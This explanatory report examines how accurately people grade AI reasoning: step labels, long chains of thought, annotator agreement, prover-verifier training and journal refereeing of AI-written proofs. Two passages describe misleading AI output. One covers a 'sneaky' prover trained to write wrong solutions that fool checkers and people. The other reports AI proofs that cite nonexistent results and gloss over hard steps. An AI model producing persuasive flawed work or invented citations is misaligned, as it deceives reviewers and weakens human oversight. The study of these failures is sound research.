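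The effect of pay is harder to assess, because none of these comparisons varied it. Experts may grade more carefully because the work pays better, or less carefully because the fee means little to them. Experts also often get more help. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, had official solutions, and most had advanced degrees in mathematics. A fair test would have experts and generalists grade the same solutions for the same pay and with the same time, and would give a reference solution to a random half of each group.

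### When a reference solution can replace expertise

A generalist with a reference solution is most likely to match an unaided expert when a problem is hard to solve but each step is easy to check. Suppose an Olympiad problem asks for the number of ways to tile a board, and the reference solution lists the count for each case. A generalist can compare the model's counts with the list and find the first one that differs, while an expert without the list may first have to solve the problem. ProcessBench's doctoral-level graders hesitated for this reason until they received reference solutions.

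Experts working unaided can also be inaccurate. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in which they had published. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four out of five contained a planted error, so if the scoring only separated supported claims from the rest, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%.

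The same specialists reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI models. Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the same claims. Checking a claim against the scientific literature also differs from checking a reasoning step, since the evidence may be spread over many papers. Still, the specialists' expertise hadn't changed, so the 30-point improvement must have come from the evidence and the extra attention.

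A reference solution helps less when a grader has to understand why two solutions differ. Suppose the reference integrates a series term by term because the series converges uniformly, while the model does so because the series converges at every point. The model's reason is insufficient, but a generalist who notices the different wording may not know that the difference matters.

The only measurements here of how references affect weaker and stronger graders come from AI graders. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave AI models the official solution, a small model's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.4%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.0%. One would expect this if references mainly supplied knowledge the grader lacked. However, the gains were not statistically significant, and another model weaker than GPT-5 didn't improve.

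A reference that contains only the final answer is much less useful. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, eight AI models looked for errors in physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Seeing it raised the share of flawed solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when the answer was right and the reasoning was flawed. The models apparently compared answers more than they checked the reasoning. People may do the same, especially if they can't follow the argument.

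Reference answers can also be wrong. The same researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. When they told seven AI models that a wrong answer was correct, the models flagged error-free solutions 58 percentage points more often. In most of the newly flagged solutions, the models marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error. A generalist who trusts a faulty reference could make the same mistake, while an expert might notice that the reference is wrong.

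## Grading long chains of thought

Most of the solutions discussed so far would fit on a page or two. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, write far more. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains from three such models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain has 4,418 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly 3,000 words, and the longest has 13,246 tokens. At an ordinary pace, a person would need more than ten minutes just to read the average chain.

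Long chains also contain things that a finished solution leaves out. A model may try an approach and drop it when it fails, and a false claim in the dropped part does no harm to the answer. It may write a guess, such as "perhaps the sequence repeats every six terms". It may make a mistake and fix it 20 lines later. A late step may rely on something from hundreds of lines earlier, so the grader has to remember whether the model proved it, assumed it or has since changed it. Step labels suit text in which every line is a claim the writer still holds, and long chains are often not like that.

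### A chain that corrects itself

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and a model writes:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6.
2. So 25 + 16 = 41 numbers are divisible by 4 or 6.
3. Check this on the numbers up to 12. Adding gives 3 + 2 = 5, but only 4, 6, 8 and 12 qualify, so step 2 counted some numbers twice.
4. Perhaps those are the multiples of 24.
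5. No, 12 is on both lists, so they are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them.
6. The answer is 41 − 8 = 33.

The chain's answer is right, and steps 3, 5 and 6 justify it, but the first-error label is 2 because step 2 is false. A chain that stopped at 41 would get the same label, so the label doesn't show that this chain went on to reach the right answer. Labeling the chain "no error" would also be misleading, because it would mark adding two overlapping counts as correct.

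*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that handles this better. People graded the steps of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines and command lines. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. Spotting an earlier error and acting on it earns +1. The table applies this rule and two older ones to the example.

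| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Positive | +1 |
| 2 | Incorrect | Negative | −1 |
| 3 | Incorrect | No label | +1 |
| 4 | Incorrect | No label | 0 |
| 5 | Incorrect | No label | +1 |
| 6 | Incorrect | No label | +1 |

Uesato and colleagues' rule counts the correction as wrong. Lightman and colleagues' graders would never reach it. Fan and colleagues' rule keeps it, but graders could still disagree about step 4. They might grade it −1 because the statement is false, or 0 because the model presents it as a guess and drops it one line later.

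Agents often succeed despite wrong steps. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues collected, the share of steps labelled −1 ranged from 3.8% to 14.0% across four sets of tasks. Some of those errors may have been harmless rather than corrected. But a grader can't assume that a model has fixed a mistake just because it stops to check. DeltaBench's annotators marked each passage where a model reconsidered its work, and about 68% of these passages did not lead to the right answer. That share is probably higher than in ordinary output, because the researchers selected chains that automatic checks had flagged as likely to contain errors.

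*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents behave, used the opposite convention, with annotators recording a reasoning error in an attempt even if the model later corrected it. This makes sense for counting how often models make each kind of mistake, but the resulting labels don't indicate whether the final argument holds. For that, a grader would need to record where the model made each error and where, if anywhere, it stopped relying on that error.

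### How false alarms add up

A long chain gives the grader more chances to object to something correct. Suppose that every step in a chain is right and that the grader wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others. The grader accepts any one step with probability 1 − f, and accepts all T steps with probability (1 − f)ᵀ. The probability of flagging at least one step is therefore:

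P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

| Steps in a correct chain | f = 0.1% | f = 0.5% | f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A grader who wrongly flags 2% of correct steps is tolerable on ten-step solutions but nearly useless for deciding whether a 100-step chain is free of errors. To flag fewer than one in ten correct chains of that length, the grader could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 steps.

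False alarms also spoil first-error labels on chains that do contain an error. If the first wrong step is step k, the grader labels it correctly only by accepting the k − 1 steps before it and then noticing the error. With a false-alarm rate of f and a miss rate of m, this happens with probability (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − m). If f = 2% and m = 30%, the same grader finds the right position 63% of the time when the error is at step 6, but only 25% of the time when it is at step 51.

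Missing a wrong step matters less when a chain contains several, because the grader only has to catch one to call the chain flawed. If a chain has four wrong steps and the grader has an independent 30% chance of missing each, the grader misses all four less than 1% of the time. False alarms, by contrast, become more likely as the number of steps grows, so graders of long chains will tend to call both good and bad ones flawed.

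The formula assumes that false alarms are independent across steps, which fails in several ways. False alarms may cluster on particular chains, for example because a grader doesn't know the method a model used. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 4% on half of all chains and zero on the rest. The average is still 2%, but the grader flags 49% of correct 100-step chains instead of the 87% expected under independence. The disagreements in ProcessBench similarly clustered on hard solutions.

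Steps also repeat each other. DeltaBench describes 27% of the reasoning in its chains as redundant. A grader who has accepted a calculation once will probably accept it again, so there are fewer separate judgments than steps. Graders may also tire, and one who starts to skim will raise fewer false alarms near the end but miss more errors.

A grader who objects to step 40 may also withdraw the objection after finding a check at step 60 that proves the step right. This requires the grader to keep reading, but in the main phase of PRM800K the task ended at the first negative label. Because of these effects, the formula probably underestimates careful graders who read to the end. The problem remains, though, since even in the clustered example above the grader rejects half of all correct chains.

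### How well people agree on long outputs

Several recent studies report how well people agree when they label long reasoning or the work of agents, but most of the labels concern something other than correctness. In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for 11 kinds of inefficient or badly organized work in 200 runs by coding agents. In *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators named the reasoning strategy used in each step of answers to factual questions. Zhou and colleagues tested agreement twice, once on the function of a passage and once on the types of error in an attempt.

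| Study | What people labelled | Does it measure correctness? | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Each step of an agent's run | Yes, combined with usefulness | 89.1% | 0.767 |
| He and colleagues (ProcCtrlBench) | Process defects in a whole run | No | 83% | 0.65 |
| Zhou and colleagues, functions | What a passage does, such as planning or checking | No | 63.2% | 0.470 |
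| Zhou and colleagues, errors | Error types anywhere in a failed attempt | In part | 86.8% | 0.472 |
| Wang and colleagues, exact match | Reasoning strategy in each step | No | 51.3% | 0.508 |
| Wang and colleagues, lenient match | The same labels | No | 83.4% | 0.832 |

Only Fan and colleagues measured agreement on the correctness of individual steps. Two annotators independently labelled each of 1,000 runs, which contained 8,509 steps in total. All the annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test. Their kappa of 0.767 is high for such varied material, but the average run had only eight or nine steps, so it is weak evidence of how well people would agree on chains with hundreds.

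Fan and colleagues also gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three AI models, because a pilot had found that complex tasks made steps ambiguous and lowered agreement. Two people who see the same suggestions may agree because both follow them. The researchers reply that the final human labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the annotators can't have just copied any one model. This doesn't rule out a strong influence on the steps where all three models gave the same label.

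The tests by Zhou and colleagues are slightly reassuring. Their annotators classified 60 passages without a machine's suggestion and another 60 with one. Agreement between annotators was 63.2% without suggestions and 67.7% with them. The difference is small, but the two sets contained different passages.

Fan and colleagues' rule about dependent steps makes the 89.1% even harder to interpret. If two annotators agree that step 4 of a 16-step run is wrong and that every later step depends on the error, they will also agree on the next 12 labels. If only one of them marks step 4 wrong, they may disagree on all 13. The 8,509 labels therefore represent fewer than 8,509 separate decisions.

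### Which judgments are hardest to share

In ProcCtrlBench, agreement between reviewers depended heavily on the kind of defect. Kappa was 0.77 for needless repetition of a step and 0.75 for runs that dragged on without consolidating their progress, but 0.52 for workflows that pass work along without adding anything and 0.47 for available tools that the model can't easily discover or use. A third reviewer settled 10% of the judgments about repeated steps and 24% of those about hard-to-use tools.

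ProcCtrlBench attributes this to some defects being visible locally while others depend on the structure of the whole run. That is mostly right, but having to look far through a run can't alone make a defect hard to grade. Annotators must search the rest of the run to confirm that a step's result never affects anything later, yet kappa for that defect was 0.72. They know what to look for, and the record either contains a later use of the result or doesn't. Deciding whether a workflow adds anything, by contrast, requires an opinion about what the workflow is for.

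If the same holds for reasoning, graders should agree fairly well about a number that changes between line 10 and line 200, if they notice it, but less well about whether a strategy was reasonable. AI graders showed a similar pattern on DeltaBench, where most models were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing strategy errors.

Zhou and colleagues' two kappas of about 0.47 have different causes. In the test on functions, annotators had to put each passage into one of six categories with vague boundaries. For example, a sentence that recomputes a result could be reasoning or checking. This kappa reflects how hard it is to identify a passage's function, which a grader of a long chain often has to do before judging whether the passage is right.

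Two annotators decided whether each of 17 error types was present in each of 42 failed attempts, making 714 yes-or-no decisions each. They agreed on 86.8% of these because most types were absent from most attempts. The published figures imply that at least one annotator marked an error type as present in about 151 cases, and that both did in only about 57 of those. Because the types include failed tool calls and exhausted budgets as well as reasoning mistakes, the 86.8% doesn't measure agreement on correctness. The annotators also didn't have to agree on where an error occurred, which would have been harder.

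Wang and colleagues are unusual in reporting how long the work took. Two doctoral students labelled 775 steps, one in about 9 hours and the other in about 12, or roughly 42 and 56 seconds per step. They could assign one or two of 15 strategies to each step. They chose exactly the same labels for 51.3% of steps. Agreement was 83.4% when steps where one student's labels included all of the other's were also counted.

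The kappa of 0.832 for the lenient count is probably a little too high. It implies chance agreement of only about 1%, the same as for exact matches, although the lenient rule makes chance matches easier. Chance matches are also more likely when some strategies are very common, and "retrieval" made up a quarter of all labels in the machine-labelled training data. If chance agreement were 20%, kappa would be 0.79.

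The annotation times are more useful here than the agreement between annotators. The chains averaged only about eight steps. At the same pace, a 100-step chain would take 70 to 93 minutes, and verifying a calculation may well take longer than naming a strategy.

### Grading by section

DeltaBench concluded that grading every step of a long chain was too difficult for people, so it had them grade larger sections. It first split each chain into steps at the blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analyzing the problem or checking a result, and wrote a short summary of each section. DeltaBench further divided any section of more than 50 steps. The average chain had 16 sections and the longest had 53.

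For each section, annotators recorded whether it started a new strategy, whether it helped reach the right answer, whether it contained an error and whether the model reconsidered earlier work. If a section contained an error, they identified its first wrong step, explained the mistake and corrected it. Annotators graded every section, so an early mistake didn't end the grading. In the example about multiples of 4 and 6, one section might contain the wrong total and the next might correct it, and the labels would show both.

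Each chain in DeltaBench had three annotators and two reviewers, most of them with a master's degree or doctorate, and five more people made spot checks. Each chain cost about $15 on average, or a little under a dollar per section. The researchers had annotators label some of the same material and ordered revisions when consistency was too low, but they don't report how consistent the labels were, so it is hard to tell whether dividing the chains into sections made grading more accurate or only easier.

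Grading sections instead of steps doesn't automatically reduce false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per unit, a grader would flag 28% of correct chains with 16 sections, compared with 87% of those with 100 steps. But a section contains several steps, and a grader who still checks each one and makes the same mistakes would still flag 87% of correct chains. Sections help only if seeing a whole subtask prevents some false alarms, for instance by making it clear that a strange-looking line was a guess. That seems plausible for exploratory passages, but less so for long calculations.

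The placement of section borders also matters. If a section contains both an error and its correction, the grader must decide whether the whole section is wrong, which is the problem that sections were supposed to solve. Section labels give a PRM less precise information about what went wrong, unless the developer also uses the recorded position of the error.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

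Another remedy is to change what the models write. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school math problems. It is an early study, but it directly measured how training a model affects people's ability to check its solutions.

Researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for right answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably for solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from after it, especially for problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

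Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model as a checker. Training went in rounds:

1. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The large model practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the checker, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the checker.
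3. The researchers trained a new checker on a mixture that included these solutions, so that it could learn to catch the tricks, and the next round began.

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they did about as well as they had on solutions from the untrained model, while the model solved many more problems than before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

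Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws became smaller and more isolated, such as a single phrase translated into the wrong equation. This result comes from a pilot whose design the researchers think may be flawed. It fits their main idea, that whatever persuades a small model also tends to persuade people, but it means the same training can produce wrong solutions that are harder for people to catch.

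The method depends on the size of the checker. In the main experiments, the checker used between about one-thousandth and one-sixtieth of the large model's training compute. Training became unstable with a checker ten times smaller than the bottom of this range, and the solutions were hard to read when the checker was as large as the model being trained. The researchers suspect that a model can easily predict the mistakes of a checker much like itself. Giving people 45 seconds on a school problem tests how easily they can follow a solution, which is only part of checking a long argument carefully.

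### Grading only a rewritten proof

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the legibility tax by separating a model's chain of thought from its proof that the answer is correct. The model could think in whatever way works best and then write a clean argument for people to grade. For the example above, the argument would be one line: there are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6 and 8 multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

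This is the best of the remedies for checking whether an argument is valid. A short proof has no abandoned attempts or guesses, so a first-error label describes it well, and fewer steps mean fewer false alarms. The grader also doesn't have to decide whether to count mistakes that the model later corrected. Referees in mathematics likewise judge the submitted proof, not the author's notes.

But the labels then cover only the rewritten text. To train a PRM that guides a model while it thinks, a developer needs labels on the kind of text the model produces while thinking, and clean proofs contain no examples of when to abandon an attempt or recheck a sum. Rewriting can also turn a guess into a confident claim, or fill a gap in the original reasoning without anyone noticing.

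A model's reasoning and its final answer can also disagree. When Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the correct answer appeared in either the reasoning or the final answer, but not both, for 9.9% of questions in one factual set and 14.1% in another. Some of these cases may be differences in wording, because the final answer had to match the reference exactly while the reasoning only had to contain it. When the mismatch is real, someone who grades only the final text can't tell whether the model had found the right answer and then discarded it.

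## Errors that pass mathematical refereeing

Journals have used people to check finished proofs for much longer than AI developers have. A mathematics referee usually knows the subject better than a paid annotator and spends far more time on each argument. Journals still publish an unknown number of wrong proofs.

### What referees check

Editors disagree about how much a referee should check. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered the question about proofs, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six admitted being happy with a referee who checked some.

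The editors also estimated that, on average, 52.3% of referees check correctness well. Editors of top journals put the share at 61.3% and editors of mid-level journals at 42.5%. The 52.3% is an average of at most 13 editors' impressions of how carefully referees work, not the rate at which referees detect errors.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) is based on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on 100 technical reports, in which referees comment on correctness. Editors usually ask only one person to check a paper because the work takes so long. Interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, and some had spent 50 hours or more.

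Referees rarely read every line with the same care. They concentrate on the few steps the argument depends on, which they can often identify because they know where earlier attempts failed. They also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They pass over what looks plausible. One interviewee had found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and "simply believed the second part". Many referees also check the work of well-known authors less closely, though they trust these authors less when they write outside their usual field.

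This is a sensible use of limited time, but it has a predictable weakness. Authors have usually checked the steps that worried them, so the remaining mistakes tend to be in steps that looked obvious to them and may well look obvious to the referee too.

Referees seldom find an outright error. More often they can't follow a step and report a gap, which may be a real flaw, a missing explanation or the referee's own failure to understand. One referee wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" In step grading, the same mistake would mean marking a correct step as wrong.

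Other gaps turn out to be serious. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, he emailed Wiles questions over a summer. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had already heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course without noticing the flaw. Sometimes nobody can settle whether a paper is wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both believed to be wrong, but they still hadn't found a mistake.

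### Why refereeing has no known miss rate

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many wrong papers referees stopped and how many they let through. Suppose referees stopped 100 wrong papers, and readers later found errors in 20 published ones. If there are no others, the referees missed 20 of 120, or 17%. If another 200 wrong papers remain undiscovered, the known errors are the same, but the referees missed 220 of 320, or 69%.

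Mathematicians usually find a mistake only when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and the author is often the one who finds it. Errors in papers that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, so the number of undiscovered errors could be large.

The number of errors that referees catch is also unknown. Journals keep referee reports private and reject many papers for being unimportant rather than wrong. When a referee reports a gap and the author fills it, nobody records whether the original step was false or merely unexplained.

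Existing counts of published errors don't help much in estimating how common such errors are. Greiffenhagen mentions Maurice Lecat's 1935 catalogue of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, and an editor's half-joking estimate that 50% of printed mathematics papers are flawed. Most interviewees thought that serious mistakes were rare, but they could judge only by the mistakes that had been discovered.

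Agreement between referees is easier to measure. Because journals usually use one referee, Geist and colleagues looked at conferences, which use several. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. These figures measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, not on whether its proofs are right. Conference referees may state that they did not check the details, so two can agree to accept a paper without either having checked its proofs.

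### Accepted results that were wrong

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw 11 years later. Mathematicians eventually proved the theorem with the help of a computer. Because the theorem is true, readers could not have detected Kempe's error from his conclusion alone.

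In a recent example from economic theory, the result itself was false. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes a proposition in Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. Tirole showed that one quantity shrinks toward zero and concluded that the interest rate must approach a fixed level. That doesn't follow, because the economy's capital could shrink toward zero at the same time and push the interest rate up without limit. Ngoc-Sang Pham and Toda published a counterexample in 2026.

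Tirole's paper shows that readers can fail to find an error quickly even in a famous paper, contrary to what one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees expected of important papers. Many people who cited Tirole's paper probably used its conclusions without working through the part of the proof that contains the error.

Toda discusses three other published papers with errors, but these cases are different. In one by Narayana Kocherlakota, the proposition was correct but its proof was wrong. The proof assumed that a sequence that doesn't converge must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample, because it keeps moving between −1 and 1 in steps that shrink toward zero. The second paper is by John Stachurski and Toda, who had to add assumptions to repair the proof. The third case is a dispute over whether a model's "bubbles" meet the standard definition,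 and the paper's authors have defended their work.

Toda chose all four papers because their errors were already known, so they can't show how common such errors are, but they do suggest how errors get past referees. Ten referees and advisers at four journals evaluated the paper by Stachurski and Toda. Toda, as a coauthor, inferred from the reports that none of them seemed to have read the proof, which would explain why so many missed the error.

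Toda also asked AI models to check the papers. Every model at first judged Tirole's result correct, and found the flaw only after Toda pointed to the faulty inference. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the errors in the Kocherlakota and Stachurski papers without such help, though it may have seen the published corrections in training.

### Thirty referees grade AI-written proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) put AI-written proofs through a process much like journal refereeing and published the reports. They gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, call public models many times and have them check each other's work. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

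The organizers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each solution. The referees didn't know which system had written what. They met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and gave each solution one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections concern style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
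- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant work.
- **Rejection:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them to imagine a mathematician with the right background fixing the error. The error was minor if the referee was so confident in the fix that nobody would need to review it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

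This rule is clearer than what most step graders receive because it is based on a specific action the referee would take, but it still depends on how confident the referee is. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell near this "somewhat murky threshold".

The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution and published a summary of the reports. The table below shows how often those summaries describe agreement on the grade.

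| Editors' verdict | Solutions | Referees agreed | Referees split or debated the grade | Summary doesn't give every grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Major revisions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection | 19 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 39 | 22 | 2 | 15 |

Both recorded disagreements were between neighbouring grades. On a solution to a computability theory problem, the referees agreed that the mathematics was correct, but one wanted minor revisions and the other found the proof essentially flawless. On a problem about matroids (abstract models of independence), the referees debated whether a gap in the solution warranted major revisions or rejection. The solution relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature, and the referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

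Referees therefore agreed on the grade in 22 of the 24 cases where the summaries are clear. This probably overstates how often they would agree if they worked alone. They could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organizers told them to make their own judgments. Many of the solutions were also plainly inadequate. Several were presented as only partial, and two were attempted proofs of the opposite of the right answer.

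The organizers planted no errors, and nobody has published an independent check of the 17 solutions that passed. So the second batch provides expert judgments of real AI proofs, but no measure of how often referees miss errors.

### What AI-written proofs gloss over

The referees repeatedly found that AI systems explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some solutions said that a key step followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. The co-organizer Nikhil Srivastava describes this as an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument is difficult (Moskowitz, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*).

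Several of the rejected solutions show how this works:

- On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, and the paper contained no such statement.
- On a probability problem, two systems relied on lemmas that their cited sources did not contain. Referees found a counterexample to one. The other was close to an open conjecture.
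- On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions of total size zero. The whole difficulty of the problem was in those exceptions.

The editors noted that a non-expert would find it hard to isolate the last of these errors. The cited result is close to a real one, and much of the rest of the argument is correct. A paid annotator who recognized the result might easily label the step correct.

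Even good solutions had citation problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the models made up facts even when told explicitly to check their references. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting an earlier proof. Two of them reused the proof's labels but never cited it, and the third cited the paper only as background to another part. Referees could have called this plagiarism in a human submission, but the mathematics was sound, so they asked for minor revisions. A dataset of step labels would need a separate label for such faults, because a missing citation does not make a step false.

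Correct solutions were also hard to check. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. A referee objected to an unclear step in one correct proof, but the step followed immediately from a textbook formula in linear algebra. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organizer, considered the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the main findings.

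### A benchmark built from the referee reports

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned some of these reports into FirstProofGradingBench, a small test for AI proof checkers. They discarded every solution from one system whose proofs contained many errors. From the rest, they kept a solution only if every referee had found it essentially flawless or every referee had judged that it needed at least major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed.

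Disagreement between referees does not explain all 23 exclusions. The discarded system was almost certainly Princeton's, which accounts for ten of them. The other three systems produced 29 solutions, of which 13 received major revisions or rejection, 11 received minor revisions and 5 were essentially flawless. All 13 failures are in the benchmark, so the other 13 exclusions must be the 11 with minor revisions and 2 of the flawless ones. Referees had agreed on minor revisions for at least six of those 11, but Barkallah and colleagues left them out because minor revisions is a middle grade.

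If Barkallah and colleagues applied their selection rule as they describe it, referees also disagreed about the two excluded flawless solutions, with at least one referee giving each a lower grade. Together with the summaries, this means that referees gave different grades to at least 3 and at most 15 of the 39 solutions. No referee would have passed any of the 13 failures. The referees therefore disagreed mainly about how good or bad a solution was, and rarely, if ever, about whether it should pass.

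A model then merged the referees' objections into a list of 24 distinct errors. Barkallah and colleagues treat this list as complete, so they count any other objection from an AI checker as a false alarm. That seems optimistic, because a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to look for another. Geist and colleagues note that journal reports recommending rejection tend to be much shorter than others, sometimes only a few lines.

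The researchers used the benchmark to test a method in which a model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one separately. In a single run, the method found 66% of the listed errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. With each method, about a quarter of the model's objections matched no listed error, but some of those may have been correct.

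Their larger benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 109 errors that authors disclosed in their own papers. The 100 mathematics papers appeared online between 2023 and 2025. One author withdrew a lemma and no longer knew whether the main result was true, while another corrected a calculation and the main results survived. After eight runs with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. Human referees could take the same test if they had not seen the corrections, but Barkallah and colleagues tested only AI models.

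### Slips in fifty theorems from a leading journal

Restating published theorems in a formal language can also reveal errors that experts missed. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, did this for the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals. They spent ten months writing the statements by hand in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They then reviewed each statement in depth for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and departures from the paper. After that, they had AI models audit the statements and checked the models' findings themselves.

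| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as stated | 7 |
| Lean version contained a mistake | 11 |

The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. One theorem about polynomials holds only for degree 3 or higher, and another needs a set to be nonempty. An expert would supply most of these conditions without thinking, so the Annals referees may have noticed the omissions and said nothing. Someone who labels statements strictly as true or false would still have to mark these theorems false.

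Browning and colleagues list ten such slips in nine papers. They noticed two during their own review, and the AI audit found the other eight. The slips are trivial, but the reviewers were looking for exactly this kind of omission, so the result reflects worse on human checking than it might seem to. However, the list contains only slips that somebody found, and the reviewers may have silently filled in some conditions they considered obvious.

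The mistakes in the Lean versions are more worrying for anyone who relies on human review. After mathematicians with Lean experience had checked the 50 statements in depth, 11 of them (22%) were still wrong. Browning and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the review caught, so we can't calculate the share it missed. But the result shows that careful experts can miss errors in short texts even with the original in front of them. The researchers fixed all 11 statements before releasing the dataset.

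None of this tests the proofs in the papers. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted computer-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so those 40 statements are true, but their published proofs could still contain flaws. The 50 papers are also an unusual sample, because the researchers started with the theorems easiest to state in Lean.

### How refereeing compares with paid step grading

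In both kinds of work, people are likely to miss errors in claims that look routine and in citations that overstate real theorems. First Proof's referees were specialists in each problem's field, so annotators with less expertise would probably miss more of these errors.

Journal referees and step graders have very different incentives. Referees usually work for little or no pay, and editors hold the author responsible for mistakes. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the responsibility at 100% for the author and 85% for the referee. The AI model that wrote the solution has no reputation to lose, so only the grader vouches for the label. Developers can also test graders on solutions whose errors are already known, as Lightman and colleagues did, while a journal referee may never find out about a missed error. Step graders may therefore be more careful than referees, unless they earn more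 by working faster.

They also have much less time. If each of First Proof's 39 solutions received two or three reports, the 30 referees wrote about three or four reports each. Over two days, that allows half a day or a little more for each solution. A paid grader may have only minutes, although school word problems take far less time to grade than a 12-page proof.

A referee can skip a plausible section of a long paper, whereas a step grader has to record a verdict on every line up to the first error, so fewer steps should go unread. But a grader can click "correct" without checking the step, and the resulting label looks the same as one based on a careful check.

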